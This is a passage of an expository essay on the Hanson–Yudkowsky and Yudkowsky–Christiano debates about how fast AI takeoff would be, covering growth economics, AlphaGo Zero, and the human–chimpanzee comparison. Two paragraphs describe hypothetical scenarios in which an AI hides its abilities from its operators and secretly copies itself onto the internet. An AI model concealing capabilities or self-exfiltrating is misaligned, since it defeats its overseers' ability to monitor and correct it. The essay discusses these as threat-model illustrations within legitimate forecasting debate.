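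Yudkowsky also made a concession. He described Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon control the whole market. Hanson answered that being 10% better at one thing is rarely a huge advantage. Yudkowsky had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst still took ten years to close. He accepted Hanson's point "in real life", though only because markets are inefficient.

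### The vote

The audience voted before and after the debate.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion | 45 | 32 | −13 |
| Against the motion | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Total with an opinion | 85 | 65 | −20 |

Hanson won, although he finished with fewer supporters than he had started with. Among people who gave an opinion, the share in favour fell from 53% to 49%, but the number of people who gave one fell by almost a quarter. When the moderator said that many more people were now undecided, Hanson told them, "Good. You should be undecided."

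The moderator also called the tally "highly unscientific". Some people may not have handed in a second sheet, and the totals don't show whether anyone changed sides. Hanson thought people could probably infer little about him from the result, since contrarians usually win such debates. He had won an earlier one against the economist Bryan Caplan, in which his votes rose from 10 to 20 while Caplan's fell from 42 to 25. At Jane Street neither side gained votes. If the tally shows anything, it is that ninety minutes of argument made people less sure of their views without bringing them closer to either speaker's.

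### How chunky the insights are

Four days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. An insight is chunky if it makes a large difference by itself. Hanson excluded chip speed and the ease of editing software because every competing team would have them.

He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights. Two came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The other four were that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, as if one mechanism lay behind them all; that people make systematic errors in reasoning, which leaves room for a better design; that the invention of science had allowed progress in many fields; and that researchers trying to build general AI worked on architecture and shared little content.

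Hanson had another explanation for each. Abilities might correlate because people who are clever in different ways have children together. People might make errors because they trade accuracy for speed and reduced effort. Science needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change to their brains. Only a few researchers concentrated on architecture, and their choice hardly proved that architecture brings huge gains.

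His own first reason, of five, was research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Second, he argued that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population but only made that ability grow faster, so its main effect must have been on how innovations spread. Third, older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were nearly always old ones rearranged. Fourth, he cited Lenat's verdict on Eurisko. Fifth, he said that recent successes such as Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, owed more to cheap hardware and many small contributions than to new architecture.

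The two men agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about what explained them. The lists therefore did little to settle the key issue, though Hanson had stated it more clearly than anyone had in 2008. A simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the missing insights would together make an AI a million times as capable, each multiplying its ability by the same factor, and that each of two projects has a 50% chance of having found any given insight. The typical gap between the projects (one standard deviation) is then a factor of about 22 if there are ten insights, but only about 1.4 if there are a thousand. Sharing insights would narrow both gaps, and both would widen if each insight helped a project find the next.

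### Reference class tennis

In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained about arguments that AI will behave as some earlier thing did because the two are alike. He called this "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and everyone in the debate seemed to use a different set. Hanson used farming and industry, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the steady improvement of computer chips. Another writer used evolution, and so expected a future of ruthless competition. Yudkowsky said he had never been able to talk Hanson out of his "one true analogy".

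Hanson replied in February 2013 that he had no such thing. He used the arrival of humans, farming and industry as a weak guide to how often growth suddenly speeds up and how equally people share the gains. Such events were very rare, he wrote, and each had spread its gains more equally than the last. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be new. But dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom, unless there was reason to think it unusually powerful. To judge that, he wanted people to use the economics of growth, the field that came closest to studying broad gains in ability.

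Suppose there were forty such factors. Three in forty is 7.5%, a reasonable starting estimate for the next one if nothing else is known about it. But Yudkowsky argued that a change to the mind itself does not belong in a list with the other forty. Hanson saw this, and wrote that their disagreement came down to judgement about which changes count as "basic". He trusted economists' categories for making that judgement and Yudkowsky did not, and they had left the matter there in 2008.

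### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Later that year Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into one that evidence could narrow. The quantity to measure was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, where an AI reinvests by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. As a metaphor for these returns he used k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to in the Chicago reactor. (It is a different quantity from the exponent in dy/dt = y^k.)

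If k is below one, the process fizzles out. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose gains grow only as the logarithm of the work it invests. A million units of work then yield about 13.8 units of gain, and adding those to the original million raises the yield by only about 0.00001. If k is slightly above one, growth is exponential, as in the world economy, and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one, there is an intelligence explosion.

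How soon the returns arrive also matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the reactor came late, from decaying fragments of split atoms, and without them the reaction would have died out. Because the reaction had to wait for these neutrons, its intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would get quick returns from rewriting its own code or renting servers, but slow returns from building a chip factory. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends on an AI gaining a great deal before it has to build anything.

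He then collected historical records that any theory of these returns would have to fit:

- In chess, multiplying the computing power of a fixed program adds a roughly constant number of rating points. But better programs had helped enormously. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, and a later program reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. (The comparison leaves out Deep Blue's custom chess chips, so it exaggerates the gain from software.)
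- Human evolution did not slow down as brains improved. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
- Intel had to spend exponentially more on each generation of chips, but computing power had grown faster than the spending.
- The number of scientific papers was doubling about every 27 years, while one measure of American productivity growth had fallen from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards.

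The records support different conclusions about AI, and Yudkowsky thought it would be a mistake to pick one as the model. He wanted each side to write down its causal assumptions and check whether they would have produced all of these histories. For example, someone might claim that AIs running on chips they had designed would not speed up progress, because each generation of chips is so much harder to design than the last. That claim must also fit the record of human engineers, who think at a constant speed and still doubled computing power every one to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if the difficulty rose fast enough to keep the AIs from speeding up progress, the humans would have made much less progress than they did.

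Yudkowsky borrowed this reasoning from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relationship changed. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern in past data may not hold if the behaviour that produced it changes. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's growth curves had the same weakness, since human brains had stayed much the same throughout the period they covered. He wrote that the outside view works well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's.

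Yudkowsky also expected computing power to be worth more when used for larger or faster minds than for extra copies, and most when used for better-designed minds. Hanson's model of an economy of emulations counted only the copies. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that he had not meant to imply that the other effects were negligible, and that models usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission would make Hanson's forecasts predictably too low. Given Hanson's reply, his published model is not evidence that the returns on better minds are small.

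Yudkowsky left the main question open. He had no equation that fitted all the records and no estimate of k, and he conceded that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions". He did not know whether an AI would take seconds or years to get from self-improvement to superintelligence, and he thought that probably nobody could say when the process would start. When he announced the work online, he called it a more compact successor to the foom debate and hoped that economists would work on its problems.

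### AlphaGo Zero

The debate next turned to the board game Go. According to a University of Alberta timeline, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 in a secret match in October 2015 and the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. During the second match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that everything about the program fitted his "local" model. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs. He said it had used one large insight to jump past their detailed work. Hanson replied that a Go program was like a single product, where a small team often makes a big jump. He thought an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would be more like a nation, which advances steadily because it depends on so many teams.

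AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced on 18 October 2017, learned Go without the human games that AlphaGo had begun by studying. It played against itself, with a single neural network choosing the moves, and learned from the results which moves were likely to win. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it passed the best humans after three days, using four of Google's specialised AI chips, and became the strongest version yet. By December DeepMind had extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, as *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes.

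Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson's view, the slow build-up of knowledge prevents an AI from improving rapidly, but AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better. It was also simple and didn't need parts from many different companies. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement.

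Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple, general tools that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He said he had never meant that people had already found all such tools, only that a broadly capable mind would need complicated combinations of them. He compared the news to a large terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common. Each day without an attack is slight evidence that they are not, and over a longer period the two may cancel out.

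How fast Go programs improved depends on where one starts counting. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* found that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987 and took about thirty more years to beat the best players. Yudkowsky had joked in 2016 that programs were roughly equal to the best humans for "a week in late January". In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that fast progress at Go had been possible because so few people had invested in it before.

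The evidence on locality is mixed too. DeepMind did get far ahead, but according to the Alberta timeline, researchers at the University of Edinburgh independently trained a neural network to choose Go moves at about the same time. DeepMind also published its method for the 2015 version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can do without human knowledge when it knows the rules exactly and can play unlimited practice games. Yudkowsky accepted that Go was a special case in this respect, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

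Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He said reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. The result could still support his view even though he lost the bet. Suppose his view gave such a result a 20% chance and Hanson's gave it 10%. Yudkowsky would have been right to bet against it at even odds, but it would still be one bit of evidence for his view, doubling the odds in its favour. If both men had accepted those chances and started from the figures Hanson gave in 2008, Hanson would have moved from 1% to about 2% and Yudkowsky from 10% to about 18%. The gap would have grown from 9 percentage points to 16. But Hanson thought the result carried almost no information either way.

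Yudkowsky and Hanson could easily disagree about this because they had not settled, in 2008 or in 2011, what a result in a narrow field like Go would show. In March 2016 Yudkowsky mentioned that DeepMind might next train a program from scratch, but he did not say what he would conclude if it failed. That same month, Hanson did say that he would be persuaded by a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, if it showed that some kinds of AI software advance in bigger jumps, and with more general effects, than other software does. He explained his doubts a month later in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded. He thought that the brain contains many different modules and that improving any one of them does little for the whole, which a program that plays only Go hardly tests.

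After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky and Hanson each described evidence they would like to see. Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson's side might now have to assume that the real world contains vital knowledge that even a very fast AI could not learn quickly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was false. Hanson suggested collecting evidence on how complex the most broadly capable existing systems were, even if those systems fell far short of human ability.

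## Yudkowsky and Christiano on the speed of takeoff, 2018 to 2021

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be gradual. He agreed with people who expected a fast takeoff that AI would one day be overwhelmingly powerful, but disagreed mainly about the years before that. They expected weaker systems to change little, while he thought these would already have transformed the world.

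Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that someone can build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone can build the thing itself. The second is that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

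### What Christiano meant by slow

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in 2021, he put the current rate at 3% or 4%, which doubles output in about twenty years. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow about five times as fast as usual for several years before growth sped up further.

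If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into eight years, yet it counts as slow under Christiano's definition. AI Impacts lists that definition beside those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Bostrom's terms, Christiano was arguing for a moderate takeoff.

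Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, which Yudkowsky later called "disingenuous". Christiano was holding the date of superintelligence fixed, but Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect a later one too. For example, one person might expect superintelligence in 2050 after eight years of rapid change, and another might expect it in 2030 without warning. The first person expects AI to start transforming the world eight years before superintelligence, but that is still 2042, twelve years later than the second person expects.

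Hanson and Christiano held different positions, although Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay repeated Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. Hanson relied on the history of growth and thought brain emulations would probably come first. Christiano was writing about AI that people build and train, and he argued that if a weaker AI would be valuable, somebody will already have paid to build it. Hanson's main claim was that no single project would get far ahead, whereas Christiano defined takeoff speed only in terms of world output.

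Hanson's forecast might not count as slow by Christiano's definition, because Hanson expected the jump in growth to take a few years at most, which may leave no time for a complete four-year doubling. One company could also get far ahead of its rivals during a takeoff that Christiano would call slow.

### Whether nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky to reply to the essay, and on 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky did so in a group chat, passage by passage. Christiano joined him that evening, and they later published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They talked again over the next ten days with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and for part of the time with Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts in the 2008 debate.

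Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he denied that its effect would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that the Chicago reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and that earlier nuclear experiments had produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a little more slowly. (Their gliders did fly, though without engines.) He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

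Yudkowsky saw three ways for a small difference in technology to have a large effect. First, it can greatly improve a program's abilities. AlphaGo added little to existing AI methods, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Second, a small gain in ability can change what it makes sense to do. An AI that can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to do nothing, because they would catch it, but one that can hide all of it has reason to act. Third, feedback can grow rapidly once it crosses a threshold, as it does in a nuclear reactor.

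To illustrate the feedback, Yudkowsky imagined a system at DeepMind that helps to build other AIs. The company has the next version work on itself and gives it ten times the computing power. The result is general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and it builds a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky complained that people treat each such story as his whole view, and any flaw in it as a refutation. He meant this one only to show that an earlier system could contain 95% of the code without having 95% of the effect.

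Christiano answered that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about systems containing 90% of the technology. He argued that if one AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then an AI that could do it in a month existed years earlier and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky's examples work well against a claim about how much of the technology a system contains, but less well against a claim about abilities, unless the ability itself appears suddenly, as it did in the reactor.

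They could test this on Go, where Elo ratings measure playing strength. Christiano did the calculation on 21 September, in a conversation that he, Cotra and Yudkowsky published. Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's best self-taught program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, so the program arrived eleven years early. Christiano had first estimated the lead at about five years. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he settled on ten, which he called "just a lot bigger than 5".

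Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure afterwards to make the past look predictable, but Christiano had taken the trend from a 2014 graph. Christiano still did not think AlphaGo's jump was much evidence about powerful AI, because he expected jumps wherever effort suddenly increases, as it did when a large laboratory took up Go. AlphaGo shows that a neglected field can make ten years of progress at once, but not whether the path to powerful AI will be neglected.

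### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of our effect on the world. He said natural selection added too few genes to have trained humans separately in chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. It selected them for things like chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He concluded that a small change to some designs for a mind brings a great many abilities at once, and that AI researchers might find such a change.

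Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. He had argued in *Debating Yudkowsky* that what first set humans apart mainly affected how innovations spread. On that account, most of the gap built up over many generations of copying, and a better brain alone would not have produced it. Chimpanzees raised by people are a partial test. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, they absorb a capacity for abstraction that sets them apart from other chimpanzees. This suggests that surroundings matter, though none has come close to matching a human child raised in the same surroundings. Hanson's explanation is also a weaker argument against a fast takeoff than it seems, because an AI can learn from what people have already written.

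Christiano replied that natural selection favored individuals that survived and bred, not usefulness, so the power of human groups over chimpanzee groups was almost an accident. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can jump at any time. AI developers will be aiming at usefulness throughout, so he expected it to rise steadily. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee. He thought that introducing it into the world of 2018 would almost certainly have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

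Christiano also argued that the jump from chimpanzees to humans is limited evidence that intelligence is special. Suppose that, before looking at chimpanzees, you gave a one in four chance to his story that evolution makes jumps in things it is not selecting for. Then a jump like the human one had at least a one in four chance of happening even if intelligence is an ordinary technology. Seeing the jump can therefore favour the view that intelligence is special by at most four to one, or two bits of evidence.

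Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for generality should change the curve. But he replied that evolution's aims have no bearing on which designs are possible, and that the human case proves at least one design generalises very widely. He thought Christiano had explained away the one known example and then gone back to assuming smooth progress without arguing for it. He also warned that theories that explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low prior probability, which would weaken Christiano's limit on the evidence. If such a theory had a prior probability of one in fifty, for example, the limit would be fifty to one.

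A week later Cotra asked what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans turned out to be mostly brain size. Yudkowsky said that would be "a pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff. He would find intelligence less frightening if brains improved just by growing. He doubted that size was the main difference because, if size were enough, some large animal should have become intelligent long ago. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could.

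Christiano thought that humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or in brain size plus the kind of improvements that primates had already been making. He said that elephants need big brains to run big bodies, though he admitted that unintelligent large animals were modest evidence against his view. He also said that chimpanzees were already exceptional among animals, and that the brains of both birds and primates had been growing faster and faster. He estimated that extending the relation between brain size and ability among humans down to a chimpanzee's brain size would predict an IQ of 40, about four standard deviations below average, which he found roughly right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky thought this was blatantly wrong, and objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small ones.

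Shulman explained why elephants might not have gained much from intelligence. In the follow-up that he and Yudkowsky published, he noted that intelligence correlates much more strongly with success for scientists (perhaps 0.6) than for people doing simple repetitive work (perhaps 0.2). For an animal without hands, the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05. Such an animal would gain four to ten times less from the same increase in intelligence, so selection for greater intelligence would have been weak.

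Yudkowsky narrowed his claim under questioning. He was confident that early humans had better algorithms than dinosaurs, and he thought 95% of the improvements should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. His view did not require a major new algorithm after that ancestor. Cotra thought this should make him more open to AI arriving through steady work on existing methods. He replied that the Wright Flyer had not needed a new kind of steel.

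This reply makes sense. If most of the machinery was in place millions of years before anyone built a rocket, then steady improvement of one design can lead to a sudden change in what it achieves. The chimpanzee argument then supports Yudkowsky's view of impact and Christiano's view of technology, but we can't infer from it how long the stage in between would last when people are trying to make money from the technology.

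### Output, regulation and the sudden end

Christiano had described the fast-takeoff view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his view at all. He expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. World output would stay on trend, he argued, because it combines so many separate things that speeding up one hardly changes the total. He thought an AI able to build its own machinery at the molecular scale could bypass the economy.

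Yudkowsky also thought governments would keep weaker AI from having much effect. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay came from bureaucracy. He thought opening borders and building houses would make the world much richer, but the law forbade both. He also argued that a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless on existing roads, though it could be useful in a new city built to keep out all other traffic. He believed small improvements could no longer get past these barriers, and only something as hard to suppress as Bitcoin could.

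Christiano replied that housing and medicine were the wrong places to look for early growth. He expected it in factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and data centre equipment, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse them. Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips. Yudkowsky answered that this kind of improvement soon runs out, and that every developed country had made the same mistake about borders.

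Yudkowsky conceded that chip production could be different. If computing hardware production quadrupled from 2.5% of the world economy, total output would rise only modestly, but he said this would be a much larger part of a foom than he usually imagined. He guessed that doubling the amount of hardware would bring powerful AI forward by about three months, while Christiano guessed about a year.

Christiano said his main update from the first evening was that Yudkowsky did not expect products worth $100 billion a year to come from nowhere, because of regulation and general sluggishness. Christiano had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending AI to come from nowhere should also expect such products to. Yudkowsky's position removed what had looked like the easiest way to test the two views early.

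Regulation also creates a problem for Christiano. He granted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Restricting the use of AI without slowing its development lets unused ability build up. So if Yudkowsky was right about governments, Christiano had reason to expect a more sudden takeoff even if he was right about the technology. Christiano's answer depends on regulators not interfering with factories and laboratories.

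### When AI overtakes its own researchers

Christiano expected a time when AI would make researchers and their machines together twice as productive at improving AI. Productivity might double again in six months, then in three, and so on. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if everything sped up except the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said he meant total progress, with all the real bottlenecks included. If human gatekeepers prevented it from ever doubling, he would have been wrong.

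Christiano gave a simple model of AI working alone. Humans double the quality of AI once a year. AI's own contribution grows until it matches theirs, after which doublings take six months, then three months, and so on, so that all the later doublings fit into one year. Christiano expected AI to overtake people when it was about as fast as they were, and did not see why this should happen only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

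Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He did not think anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what would go on the graph's vertical axis and when, exactly, human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution. On 21 September, though, Cotra framed the question in a way both men could use. Yudkowsky had said that going from below human ability to far above it might take two hours or a couple of years. Both men agreed that an AI able to take off in two years would exist before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether it would exist more than two years earlier.

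Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to take off by itself might be halving every year. Write F(t) for that time, in years, for an AI that someone starts in year t. Then F(t) = F₀ × 2^(−t), and the AI finishes at

t + F₀ × 2^(−t)

Starting later gives a faster AI but means waiting longer to begin. The finishing date is earliest when F(t) × ln 2 = 1, so F(t) is about 1.44 years. If people start such systems as soon as they can, the first takeoff lasts about seventeen months, and nobody sees a two-hour takeoff. For a two-hour takeoff to finish first, F would have to halve every 83 minutes or drop suddenly from "never" to a very short time.

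In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, would not take off however long it ran. Cotra suggested that the time an AI needs to take off must then fall at some point from infinity to a finite number, which Yudkowsky thought would be small and Christiano thought would be large. Christiano said this was "probably the main important disagreement".

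Yudkowsky's recurring analogy to a nuclear reactor does not settle how fast takeoff would be. A reaction just above the threshold still grows slowly. If each neutron produces an average of 1.001 neutrons in the next generation, their number takes about 693 generations to double, while at 1.1 it takes about seven. How sudden the change looks depends on how long a generation lasts and how quickly the builders raise this factor. Yudkowsky argued that AI would cross the range quickly, since people had gone from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution. He took the corresponding time for AI to be a month, or perhaps an hour, but did not show how to convert 10,000 years into either figure.

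### Trends and new ideas

Christiano thought the best quick test of a forecast was whether it extended a trend, and how far. Yudkowsky agreed that this worked for some things, such as the price of solar power, but said that people decide afterwards which trend they should have followed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the example of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would do this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky said that Moravec had been right about the hardware but wrong about AI, because he left out the algorithms. Cotra and Christiano read him as predicting human-level AI by 2030, when such computers would be cheap. That was close to what Yudkowsky expected, and Christiano thought it made Moravec one of the best forecasters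 of his time. Yudkowsky replied that nobody in 1988 had a good reason to base the forecast on the cheap computer rather than the supercomputer. Christiano partly agreed, because he could not see why the cheap one should matter either.

In a published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky on 24 September, Christiano stated his view more exactly. He said that as a field grows, it becomes rarer for one clever idea to help more than a fourfold increase in spending on computing would. Yudkowsky asked about transformers, the neural network design behind GPT-3, which a small team had introduced in 2017. Christiano checked the original paper, which was on machine translation, and found a gain over earlier methods of about a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French.

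Christiano said that this surprised him and was evidence against his view. He also counted AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as evidence against it. But he thought these were a few data points among many, and that the jumps were getting smaller. He guessed that the largest gain from a single idea was already below tenfold for translation, and would be below twofold for world-transforming tasks by the time AI could do them. If DeepMind matched the best translation results the next year with a tenth of the computing power, he would count that as significant evidence against his view. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the one from transformers, and later offered EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, as an example.

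They also disagreed about whether the existing design was enough to reach human-level AI. Christiano thought that larger versions of GPT-3, with some adjustments, would get there smoothly. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was missing a "deep core" and that powerful AI needed at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. In his published conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

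Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had a reliable way to count big insights. When Christiano listed possible changes to language models, Yudkowsky's answers about which were large implied that researchers were already making more than one large change a year, most of which helped only a little. Yudkowsky called the discovery of how to train networks with many layers one big insight with a complicated history, while Christiano saw many small insights, mostly from different places. In 2011 Hanson had named the chunkiness of insights as the key issue. Ten years later Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on how chunky the known insights had been, so the gain in computing power was a better measure than a count of insights.

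### First versions and hidden paths

Christiano drew much of his confidence from the history of other technologies. AI Impacts had looked for cases of sudden jumps in progress, and he said that apart from nuclear weapons almost nothing looked like what Yudkowsky expected of AI. He thought even the atomic bomb fell short, because the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the first bombs were not wildly better value than conventional ones. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could make the bomb look like business as usual by choosing the right graph. He also said that AI worried him more than earlier technologies because he expected it to be different.

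Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why the sizes of ships and bridges should matter at all in a debate about AI takeoff. In his view, whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person, without enormous computing power, is a fact about algorithms. He could not see why a world with such an algorithm should also have more sudden changes in bridge size.

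Shulman answered that the record covers a vast range of ideas, including those of computer science, and shows that large jumps are rare when thousands of people are working on a problem. He already expected progress to become extremely fast once AI improved AI. He argued that also expecting an unprecedented leap in algorithms at exactly the same moment required a "separate, additional miracle". If such a leap has a 5% chance and is independent of the rest, requiring it makes the whole scenario twenty times less likely. The reduction would be smaller if the leap and the self-improvement had one cause. Yudkowsky thought they did, because the idea that made an AI general would also make it able to improve itself.

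Cotra tried to explain Christiano's view through the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk. She said that first versions tend to be poor, and that aeroplanes changed travel only after decades of investment. Christiano expected smooth progress in things many people work hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in how high a machine could fly. He thought AI's equivalent of the Kitty Hawk flight had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, while Yudkowsky thought it was still to come. Bensinger objected that how poor a first version is depends on the physics of the technology. The history of flight is a weak guide to a first AI that can do AI research, because a first aeroplane cannot build a better one.

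The argument then depends on whether anyone could reach that first version unexpectedly. Christiano had written that if some sum could buy an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum could have bought an AI able to transform the world, and someone would have paid it to make a profit. Yudkowsky said this assumed that developers could control whatever they built, and that the world had no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for true and useful things that few people yet know. In a world without secrets, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it.

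Yudkowsky did not think the world prepared that well for what was coming. No one had vaccine factories waiting when Covid arrived, and shares connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company, were swinging that week over troubles he had read about weeks earlier. He also thought inventors often succeed with ideas close to, but outside, the areas where everyone else is investing. He accepted that powerful AI might instead come from the approaches that were attracting the most investment, but he expected sudden and fatal behaviour even then.

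Christiano expected companies to be spending trillions of dollars by that time, which would make another sudden jump like AlphaGo's hard to achieve. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Such fast growth in spending would bring back the conditions that allowed the jump in Go.

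### What each named as decisive

On the first evening Yudkowsky listed what might be special about the world-ending system. It might be the first that kept improving with more computing power, the first to reach "the real core of generality", or the first to pass a threshold like a reactor's. Christiano said this was the real disagreement, and that he thought all those models were "bonkers". By 24 September Christiano was asking how much progress comes from unpredictable ideas and small groups, and how much from larger budgets and many small steps. That question is easier to study than a core of generality, because people can look for evidence in AI research before any takeoff.

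Yudkowsky at first suspected that an important crux lay behind Christiano's interest in world output. Later he thought they might differ in their whole way of thinking about the future. He said that Christiano's way of thinking, if someone had used it a million years ago, would have dismissed the idea of brains overtaking evolution. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky still did not understand his position. He argued that someone following the trends would have seen brains growing faster and faster, and then culture speeding up, and would have expected the acceleration to continue.

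Each said several times that the other was answering the wrong argument. Yudkowsky had never thought that people would build powerful AI by accident, or that understanding of the world suddenly clicks into place, and the essay spends a section on each. Christiano objected most to the charge that reality kept taking people like him by surprise, since Yudkowsky would not say what he himself expected to see, and this led to a long search for something to bet on. (Cotra also quoted Yudkowsky as giving more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, which Bensinger corrected in a note: he had made no such prediction.)

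Each did name some evidence that would count against his own view. Yudkowsky said that $50 billion spent on one AI project would look a little more like Christiano's world than his own, and that $10 trillion might be twenty times as likely in Christiano's world as in his. Christiano said he would start to doubt his view if AI looked very capable but added little value, or if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in it stayed small.

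Christiano and Yudkowsky gave numerical probabilities for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one in three chance that this would happen before world output had sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 65% chance that it would happen before the world ended if the end was a long way off, and 40% if the end was within five years. He doubted that growth would rise so much before the end, so the two men were estimating the chance of nearly the same event. A proof before such growth would therefore favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, which is at most one bit of evidence. Christiano said the next day that such a proof would not surprise him much.

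## The 2021 conversations on why alignment might be hard

Yudkowsky's talks with Christiano were part of a longer series, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted in a chat room and later published. The series had begun on 5 September 2021, when Ngo asked Yudkowsky why he thought it would be so hard to align a powerful AI. They discussed this on four days over the next month. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, moderated.

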